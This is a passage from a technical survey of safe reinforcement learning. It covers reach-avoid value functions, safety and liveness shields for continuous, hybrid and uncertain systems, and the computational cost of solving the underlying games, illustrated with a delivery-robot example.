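where d is a disturbance within known limits and s′ now depends on both a and d. In the delivery example, which has no disturbance, a state k steps from Goal has the value γᵏ, and Room has the value 0. The sign is therefore correct for every γ between 0 and 1, and there is no need to raise γ during training. The magnitude can still cause trouble. At γ = 0.9, a state 100 steps away has a value of about 0.00003, and a small error in the network could change its sign.

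They also certify parts of the learned set. The software simulates a run without disturbances and calculates how far disturbances could push the real run from it at each step. If the margins of g and c exceed what this deviation could use up, the same sequence of actions is certain to succeed from a whole neighbourhood of starting states. A second, slower method uses convex optimisation to get tighter limits.

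In one test, a drone had to overtake another whose acceleration was uncertain. The learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the states in the learned set and from all sampled states in the certified set. In a highway simulation, the figures were 99.2% and 100%. On real drones, the policy succeeded from all 50 certified starting states, after Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes caused by low batteries or failures of the motion-capture system. Excluding those crashes is reasonable when testing the theorem, but the certificate accounts for uncertain acceleration and does not guarantee success when a battery runs low.

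Several papers from 2026 extend this work to random outcomes by considering how likely the agent is to succeed. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) rewrites the probability of success exactly as a sum of rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted reward only for the first safe arrival. For any fixed policy, the resulting value is positive exactly in the states from which success is possible.

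A discounted value may still greatly understate the probability of success. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value is a certified lower bound on that probability, but an arrival after T steps is weighted by γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is about 0.37 after 100 steps, even if success is certain. The method adds a correction for long tasks. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives another convergent update that preserves reachability, but leaves reach-avoid tasks and disturbances to future work.

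A target can help even if the designer cares only about safety. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) reports that, in a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a network that learned only from failures classified every state as unsafe. Without a target or a discount, the update sets the value of failures to 0 and otherwise copies the value of the next state, so a value of 0 everywhere is a consistent solution. This is the same ambiguity as in Room, but here it makes the learner too pessimistic.

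### Turning a continuous world into a finite game

Another approach divides the continuous space into cells and solves a game on them. The game's state is the cell that contains the agent, and an action may lead to any cell reachable from some point in the current cell. This over-approximates the agent's real moves, because only some of these outcomes may be possible from a particular point. The over-approximation works for safety because if every listed outcome is safe, every real one is too.

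Progress is harder to establish. Suppose the passage from Depot to Hall is divided into cells one metre long, and the robot moves 0.4 metres per step. A step from the first cell may take the robot to the second or leave it in the first. The real robot leaves the first cell within three steps, but in the game the environment can keep it there forever, so that cell has no finite rank.

To count as progress, a move has to work from every point in the cell. Suppose a kerb halfway along the first cell stops the robot. A robot that starts before the kerb never gets past it, so only one that starts beyond it succeeds. The game has the same two outcomes as it did without the kerb, so treating the outcome as random would wrongly put the whole cell in the almost-sure region. Without the kerb, cells of 0.25 metres would be small enough, because each step would take the robot at least one cell forward.

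For systems without disturbances, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) use this distinction to derive two bounds on Li and colleagues' value in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. The lower bound assumes that each action leads to the worst possible next cell, and the upper bound assumes the best.

- If the lower bound is positive, the agent can reach the target safely from every point in the cell.
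- If the upper bound is zero or negative, it can't do so from any point in the cell. (This requires a finite set of actions, or a further enlargement of the possible outcomes.)
- Otherwise the cell remains undecided, and the algorithm splits it into smaller ones.

The lower bound also limits the time to the target, so the method covers progress as well as safety. If g never exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, a lower bound of 0.5 guarantees arrival within six steps under the computed controller. A designer can stop the computation at any iteration and still have valid bounds. Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on five systems with up to five dimensions. The method assumes deterministic motion, known dynamics and a known limit on how quickly nearby states can move apart.

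### Shields for hybrid and continuous systems

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In the main example from *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), a controller must keep a ball bouncing but can hit it only when it is at least four metres up. Computing exactly which cells of the state space an action can reach is undecidable for many hybrid systems. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate each action from evenly spaced points in each cell and record which cells it reaches.

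Sampling can miss an outcome, so the evidence that the resulting shield is safe is only statistical. With two sample points per dimension on a coarse grid, a random agent behind the shield let the ball come to rest. With four or more points, the ball never came to rest in a million episodes. On a finer grid, the method took 19 minutes with four points per dimension, while a rigorous tool took 41 hours to produce a shield that is safe by construction.

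For a voltage converter, sampling two points per dimension on the coarsest grid produced a shield, but with three or four points the algorithm found no safe strategy. The extra samples revealed outcomes missing from the two-point game. The two-point shield still passed its statistical tests, perhaps because the game with more outcomes was too pessimistic for such large cells.

Shielding during training also worked better than adding the shield afterwards. In a cruise-control task, the average cost was 6,912 for an agent trained with the shield and 11,371 for one that received it only at deployment. All these shields enforce only safety. This includes the shield for "keep the ball bouncing", which sounds like a liveness property but is specified only as avoiding states in which the ball is almost at rest on the ground.

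*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) works directly with continuous states and actions. Its specifications are temporal formulas over real numbers, and a check before deployment proves that the shield will always have an allowed action. The shield can then replace a blocked action with the closest safe one.

The test used a robot that navigates by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A shield against collisions alone left many tasks unfinished, so an added rule bars the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place. The table gives success and collision rates for a well-trained agent and for the same agent without its lidar readings.

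| Shield | Trained agent: success | Collisions | Agent without lidar: success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| Collisions | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collisions and loops | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
| Both, closest safe action | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

With the collision shield, the agent without lidar stopped crashing, but 60% of its runs ended in timeouts. The loop rule and the closest safe action recovered many of these runs. The remaining collisions occurred because the shield's own lidar can miss obstacles between its beams, so the proof covered only obstacles the sensors could detect.

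The loop rule goes beyond collision avoidance, but it is still a safety property because it covers a fixed number of past steps. It doesn't guarantee arrival. If the rule forbids the delivery robot from repeating either of its last two state-action pairs, the robot can still cycle through "go", "back" and "wait" forever.

A longer memory blocks longer loops but may leave the robot without any allowed action. In one configuration, the shield found an allowed action at every step of 500 test episodes, but the formal check showed that it could run out of allowed actions.

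### Uncertain probabilities

When a specification tolerates some risk, the guarantee depends on the probabilities of each action's outcomes, which a designer often has to estimate from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust MDP, which gives a set of possible probabilities for those outcomes instead of a single estimate. The shield ensures that the agent satisfies a safety formula with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst probabilities in the set.

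The shield keeps a budget for the remaining risk. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each new budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget. The agent may randomise over these choices.

Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, and its total risk may not exceed 10%. Each room offers a profitable action with a 20% risk, so the agent may plan to take it in one room but not both. A shield that checks each room separately has no information about what the agent would have done in the other, so it has to block some safe plans. With budgets, the agent commits in advance to a risk limit for each room, such as 20% in the left and 0% in the right. This is probably why the method avoids the conflict between safety and permissiveness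 that Heck and colleagues proved for shields with a risk tolerance.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their shield "sound", meaning that every policy it allows is safe, and "optimal" (other authors might say "complete"), meaning that it allows every safe policy. This holds exactly if the shield uses the true lowest risks. If it uses upper bounds on them, the paper gives a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. "Safe" here means safe for the worst probabilities in the set, so the shield may still block a policy that would be safe in the real environment. More data reduces this effect.

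Tests of the method used variants of three environments, including Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the sets of probabilities were sometimes too large for any shield to meet the threshold. Otherwise the robust shields met it, and their rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the data grew. Shields based on single best estimates often failed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The evaluation used only three random seeds and 15 episodes, so the main evidence for safety is the proof, whose guarantee holds with 95% confidence in these tests.

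The method doesn't guarantee that the agent eventually reaches a goal, because it covers only the safety fragment of LTL. That fragment includes deadlines such as "deliver within ten steps", so a designer could still use the shield to enforce a deadline with a chosen probability.

Extending the method to an unbounded goal would bring back the problem of transitions that exist only in the model. No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, although a single observation proves that it can happen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a minimum probability for every real transition. If that minimum is 1% and an action has always led to the same state, 368 samples are enough to rule out any other outcome for that action at their interval's 95% confidence level. With a minimum of 0.1%, it takes 3,688 samples.

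## What does it cost to compute these shields?

Even with a correct finite model, a designer may be unable to compute a shield because the game can be too large to solve. The computational work comes from translating the specification into an automaton, building the product of that automaton with the model, and solving the game on the product. This method works for every ω-regular objective. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that a deterministic parity automaton can express any such objective, and that its product with a game graph is a parity game.

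### Translating the task

The size of the automaton depends on how much it has to remember, so similar-looking tasks can require automata of very different sizes. Suppose the delivery robot serves ten rooms.

| Task | Automaton states |
|---|---|
| Visit all ten rooms in a fixed order | 11 |
| Visit all ten rooms in any order | 1,024 |
| Keep visiting all ten rooms forever | 10 |

If the robot can visit the rooms in any order, the automaton has to track which ones the robot has visited. Ten rooms have 2¹⁰ possible subsets, and each additional room doubles that number. Requiring the robot to visit every room infinitely often takes a smaller automaton, which waits for the first room, then the second, and so on, ignoring visits out of turn and starting over after the last room. This works because such a robot always eventually reaches the room the automaton is waiting for.

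In the worst case, the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. If a formula of length k needed exactly 2 to the power 2ᵏ states, a formula of length 5 would need about 4 billion. Many useful tasks need far fewer. "Deliver once, then park in Room" needed only three, not counting the ban on Crash.

### Building the product

Suppose the robot works in a warehouse with 10,000 cells, and its task has a 20-state automaton and a deadline counter with 50 values. The product then has 10,000 × 20 × 50 = 10 million states. With five actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, it has 100 million edges.

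The task has a deadline, which makes it a safety property, so the solver needs only one backward pass over the edges. A program that handles 100 million edges per second would finish this pass in a second. Storing the winning region takes one bit per state, or 1.25 megabytes for 10 million states.

Without the counter, the product has only 200,000 states and 2 million edges. But if the task is a Büchi objective, the solver has to repeat the backward pass each time it discards states. If each pass discarded only one state, the solver would process 400 billion edges, which would take over an hour at the same speed. The five-state map needed two passes, and even ten passes on this product would take only a fifth of a second.

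For a single deadline, the rank-based deadline shield avoids the 10 million states, because it needs only one rank for each of the 200,000 pairs.

Tracking other moving objects makes the product much larger. Adding a second robot that may be in any cell increases it from 10 million to 100 billion states, which take 12.5 gigabytes to store even at one bit per state.

### Solving the game

The table gives worst-case costs up to a constant factor, for a game graph with n states and m edges.

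| Objective | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Safety | m |
| Reach-avoid, sure | m |
| Reach-avoid, almost sure | nm |
| Büchi, or "eventually always" | nm |
| GR(1) with k assumptions and g goals | kgn² set operations |
| Parity with priorities up to d | n^(d + O(1)) with Zielonka's algorithm; polynomial by a result of November 2026 |
| Parity with an opponent and random moves | polynomial by the same result |
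| Full LTL | doubly exponential in the length of the formula |
| Reach-avoid under partial observability | exponential in n |

Anand and colleagues give the linear bound for safety, and Bertrand and colleagues give it for reachability. The solver achieves this bound by counting, for each action, the outcomes that are not yet in the attractor. When a state joins the attractor, the solver lowers the count of every action that may lead there. When an action's count reaches zero, the state it is taken from joins the attractor too. The solver therefore handles each edge only once.

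The Büchi algorithm repeats this pass at most n times, because every round except the last discards at least one state. This explains the bound nm, which Anand and colleagues also give for "eventually always" objectives. The algorithm for almost-sure reach-avoid regions has the same two nested loops.

Bloem and colleagues' bound for GR(1) contains n² rather than the n³ set operations that three nested loops would suggest, because the algorithm can reuse sets from earlier rounds. They count set operations rather than edges because their tools handle whole sets of states at once.

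Under partial observability, a designer can solve the game on belief supports. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ of them, so exponential time is enough. Junges and colleagues describe the problem as EXPTIME-hard, so it is EXPTIME-complete. Full LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm in general, because some problems solvable in exponential time provably have none. Unlike conclusions drawn from NP-hardness, this doesn't depend on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP.

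### Parity games since autumn 2026

For decades, nobody knew whether parity games could be solved in polynomial time. The best general bound, found in 2017, was quasipolynomial, meaning the running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

Recent progress came from converting parity games into games with numerical rewards. In a parity game with n states, each state with priority p gets the reward (−n)ᵖ. The agent can win the parity game exactly when it can keep its long-run average reward above zero, because the reward for the highest priority on any simple loop outweighs the rewards for all the lower ones together. For the delivery robot's three winning states, Goal has priority 2 and reward 9, while Depot and Hall have priority 1 and reward −3 each. The robot earns 3 in total for a round trip and −3 per step for waiting at Depot.

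A further reduction leads to discounted games, whose values a solver can approximate by repeated updates. But the rewards can be enormous, so the discount factor has to be extremely close to 1, and the solver may need exponentially many updates. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm that keeps a box containing the solution and repeatedly shrinks every side to 7/8 of its length. Deciding which face of the box to move takes quasipolynomial time. The method also solves stochastic parity games, where the agent faces both an opponent and random moves.

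The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model, contains quasipolynomial algorithms for several related games. Soleymani and Farina say that one of these algorithms is for mean-payoff parity games, the games Bouyer and colleagues use to find the smallest penalty for blocked actions.

In November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, listed a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which players take turns and see the whole state. Soleymani and Farina recall that the standard versions of these games reduce to one another in polynomial time, and that parity games reduce to them. Parity games and stochastic parity games therefore have polynomial-time algorithms too. (A year earlier, van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, had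 presented an algorithm for parity games that runs in time n²(n + m). Soleymani and Farina still cite only quasipolynomial bounds for them, so that result seems not to have gained general acceptance.)

The practical effect on shields is probably small for now. Most of the robot's tasks need two or three priorities, and Zielonka's algorithm was already polynomial for a fixed number of priorities. Synthesis from full LTL doesn't get faster in the worst case either. The automaton may have doubly exponentially many states and exponentially many priorities, and raising 2^(2ᵏ) to the power 2ᵏ gives 2^(2²ᵏ), which is still doubly exponential. The bottleneck is translating LTL into the automaton, which a faster game solver doesn't speed up.

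If an MDP has no opponent and the designer accepts almost-sure success, the winning region can be computed in polynomial time without solving a parity game. For each even priority p, the algorithm deletes the states with higher priorities and finds the maximal end components in what remains. It keeps those that contain a state with priority p, since a fair agent inside them succeeds with probability one. The winning region consists of the states from which the agent can reach some kept component with probability one.

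The problem is harder if both players move at once. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* shows that, for parity objectives, approximating an agent's best probability of success is in the class TFNP. Problems in this class always have a solution, and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.

### The price of a template

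Anand and colleagues prove that computing a strategy template has the same worst-case time bound as computing one winning strategy with the standard algorithm: m for safety objectives, nm for Büchi objectives, and n^(d + O(1)) for parity objectives. For a Büchi objective, the software first finds the winning region in time nm. It then builds the live groups in at most n rounds, each needing at most one pass over the edges, so the total time stays proportional to nm. Extracting a strategy from the finished template takes time m.

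The bound for parity templates still comes from Zielonka's recursion, because the algorithm records the template's rules during that recursion. A faster solver doesn't automatically produce these rules. A designer could turn any memoryless winning strategy into a template by marking all the agent's other edges as unsafe, but this would leave the agent no freedom.

Templates save the most computation when several objectives share a map. Suppose a game has 100 states and 300 edges, and each objective uses priorities from 0 to 3. The table uses these numbers to calculate the worst-case bounds that Anand and colleagues give for their method and for GenZiel, the complete solver they compared it with.

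| Objectives | Combining templates | GenZiel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10²⁴ |

These are upper bounds without constants, so they don't predict running times. GenZiel solved most of the test games in well under a second. Combining templates takes less computation partly because the method may miss solutions.

### Measured times

The largest-scale measurements for a liveness shield come from Overcooked-AI, the simulated kitchen. Anand and colleagues enlarged one kitchen layout step by step and listed every possible state and action, producing game graphs with between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Their Python prototype took up to about an hour to compute a STAR on a 32-core machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. This computation is needed only once, before deployment.

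Processing 2.2 million states in an hour is about 600 states per second. At that rate, the 10 million states of the warehouse example would take four and a half hours. If the time grew with the square of the number of states, as the Büchi bound permits, it would take about 21 hours. Either time might be acceptable for a robot that stays in one building for years, but not for one that gets a new map every morning.

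The number of states alone is a poor guide to how much computation a shield needs. Under partial observability, the solver has to handle sets of states instead of single ones, and the largest model that Carr and colleagues covered with a single shield was about 200 times smaller than the largest kitchen.

At runtime, a STAR needs only a few counter updates and some arithmetic on the action probabilities for each decision. A new task always requires solving a game for that task on the same graph, and if its template conflicts with the existing one, the software has to recompute the templates. A broken action requires a new computation only if it causes a conflict.

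### Symbolic representation

A solver can store a set of states as a logical formula instead of a list. In the warehouse example, 14 bits encode the cell, 5 the automaton state and 6 the counter, so 25 bits describe any product state. If the set has a regular structure, a binary decision diagram, which is a graph that tests one bit after another, can represent millions of states with a few nodes. The solver computes predecessors for the whole set at once.

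The winning region is exactly the same, so this technique is as sound for liveness as for safety. However, the saving isn't guaranteed, because the diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests the bits. To represent "both robots are in the same cell", the diagram has to compare two 14-bit positions. It needs 44 nodes if it tests the bits in pairs (the first bit of both positions, then the second, and so on), but 49,151 if it tests all the bits of one position first, because it then needs a separate branch for every possible value of that position.

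### Dropping features

Removing a feature with v possible values divides the number of states by up to v. A parcel's colour, for example, can be removed without loss if it affects neither the robot's movements nor the task. In general, merging states is exact when they have the same actions, each action leads to the same merged groups from all of them, and the specification does not distinguish between them.

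A designer who keeps only the features that matter for safety may remove some that matter for the task. Suppose the robot can't reach Goal on an empty battery, but the battery level has no effect on crashes. If the model omits the battery level, "ahead" appears to work sometimes and fail at other times. If the solver lets the opponent choose the outcome, it finds no strategy that guarantees delivery, so the shield is useless but its guarantees are not false. If the solver treats the outcome as random, it finds that the robot will eventually reach Goal by retrying, which is wrong once the battery is empty. Dropping a relevant feature is therefore sound for sure winning, but not for almost-sure winning unless the same progress is possible from every merged state.

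Anand and colleagues suspect that merging states with similar shielding requirements would let STARs handle larger kitchens, and leave this to future work.

### Composition

To reduce computation time, a designer can divide the map or the specification. Carr and colleagues saved a lot of time by dividing the map, but they proved this method sound only for avoiding forbidden states, not for reaching the goal.

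Dividing the specification works well with templates. Suppose the robot has to keep visiting each of three places. An automaton for the whole task has three states and triples the size of the game, whereas three separate templates use the original map. If the combined templates have no conflict, every strategy that follows them completes all three tasks, so the method is sound for liveness. The map stays small only for objectives that the designer can express as priorities on the map itself, and a task such as "visit these ten rooms in any order" still needs an automaton.

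Safety shields are easy to combine by allowing only the actions that all of them allow, but this may leave the agent with no allowed action. With liveness shields, the agent can also get stuck even when it always has an allowed action. If one shield allows only "wait" and "go" at some state and another allows only "wait" and "back", the agent can only wait there, and neither task progresses.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

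Online shielding computes the shield while the agent runs, and only for the states it may soon reach. On a warehouse grid, at most 221 cells lie within ten moves of the robot. With the 20-state automaton, that gives at most 4,420 pairs to examine instead of 200,000. This computation has to finish before the agent's next decision.

A limited look-ahead is enough for safety if it covers the longest period over which a mistake can become unavoidable. In the water tank example, a three-second look-ahead catches every unsafe opening of the valve, since the controller can close the valve after that. A car that needs eight seconds to stop requires a longer look-ahead.

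For liveness, a short look-ahead fails in two ways, the first of which is that it can miss large traps. Suppose Room opens onto a maze of 5,000 cells with no exit. A shield that looks ten steps ahead from Hall finds only open corridors and no evidence that Goal has become unreachable. If it allows every action that it can't prove wrong, it lets the robot into the maze. Blocking every action that doesn't guarantee a delivery within ten steps would keep the robot out, but it would also block everything whenever Goal is more than ten steps away. A look-ahead can prove that a place is a trap only if it explores all of it, which was possible when Room was a single state.

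A short look-ahead also can't prevent procrastination, even when Goal is within range. At Depot, the shield finds a two-step route to Goal and allows "wait", because the route will still exist afterwards. At the next step, it repeats the calculation and allows "wait" again. To force progress, the shield has to track how long the robot has already waited, as a deadline shield or a STAR does.

A designer can repair the first failure by storing a region from which the goal is known to remain reachable. This region can be much smaller than the full winning region, provided it is productive in Junges and colleagues' sense. The online shield allows an action only if it finds a guaranteed way back into the stored region after every possible outcome. The states along the way back can be added to the region, because the robot can return from them and continue to the goal. If the search runs out of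 time, the shield blocks the action and the robot stays in the stored region.

Ranks can fix the second failure. Suppose the shield looks ten steps ahead and requires the robot to end every ten-step period at a lower rank than it started, or at the target. The robot can act freely for most of each period, and the shield intervenes only when the robot would otherwise run out of time to lower its rank. From a state with rank 5, the robot makes a delivery within 50 steps. The designer still has to compute the ranks in advance, perhaps on a coarser map, and the real robot must be able to make the progress that each rank implies.
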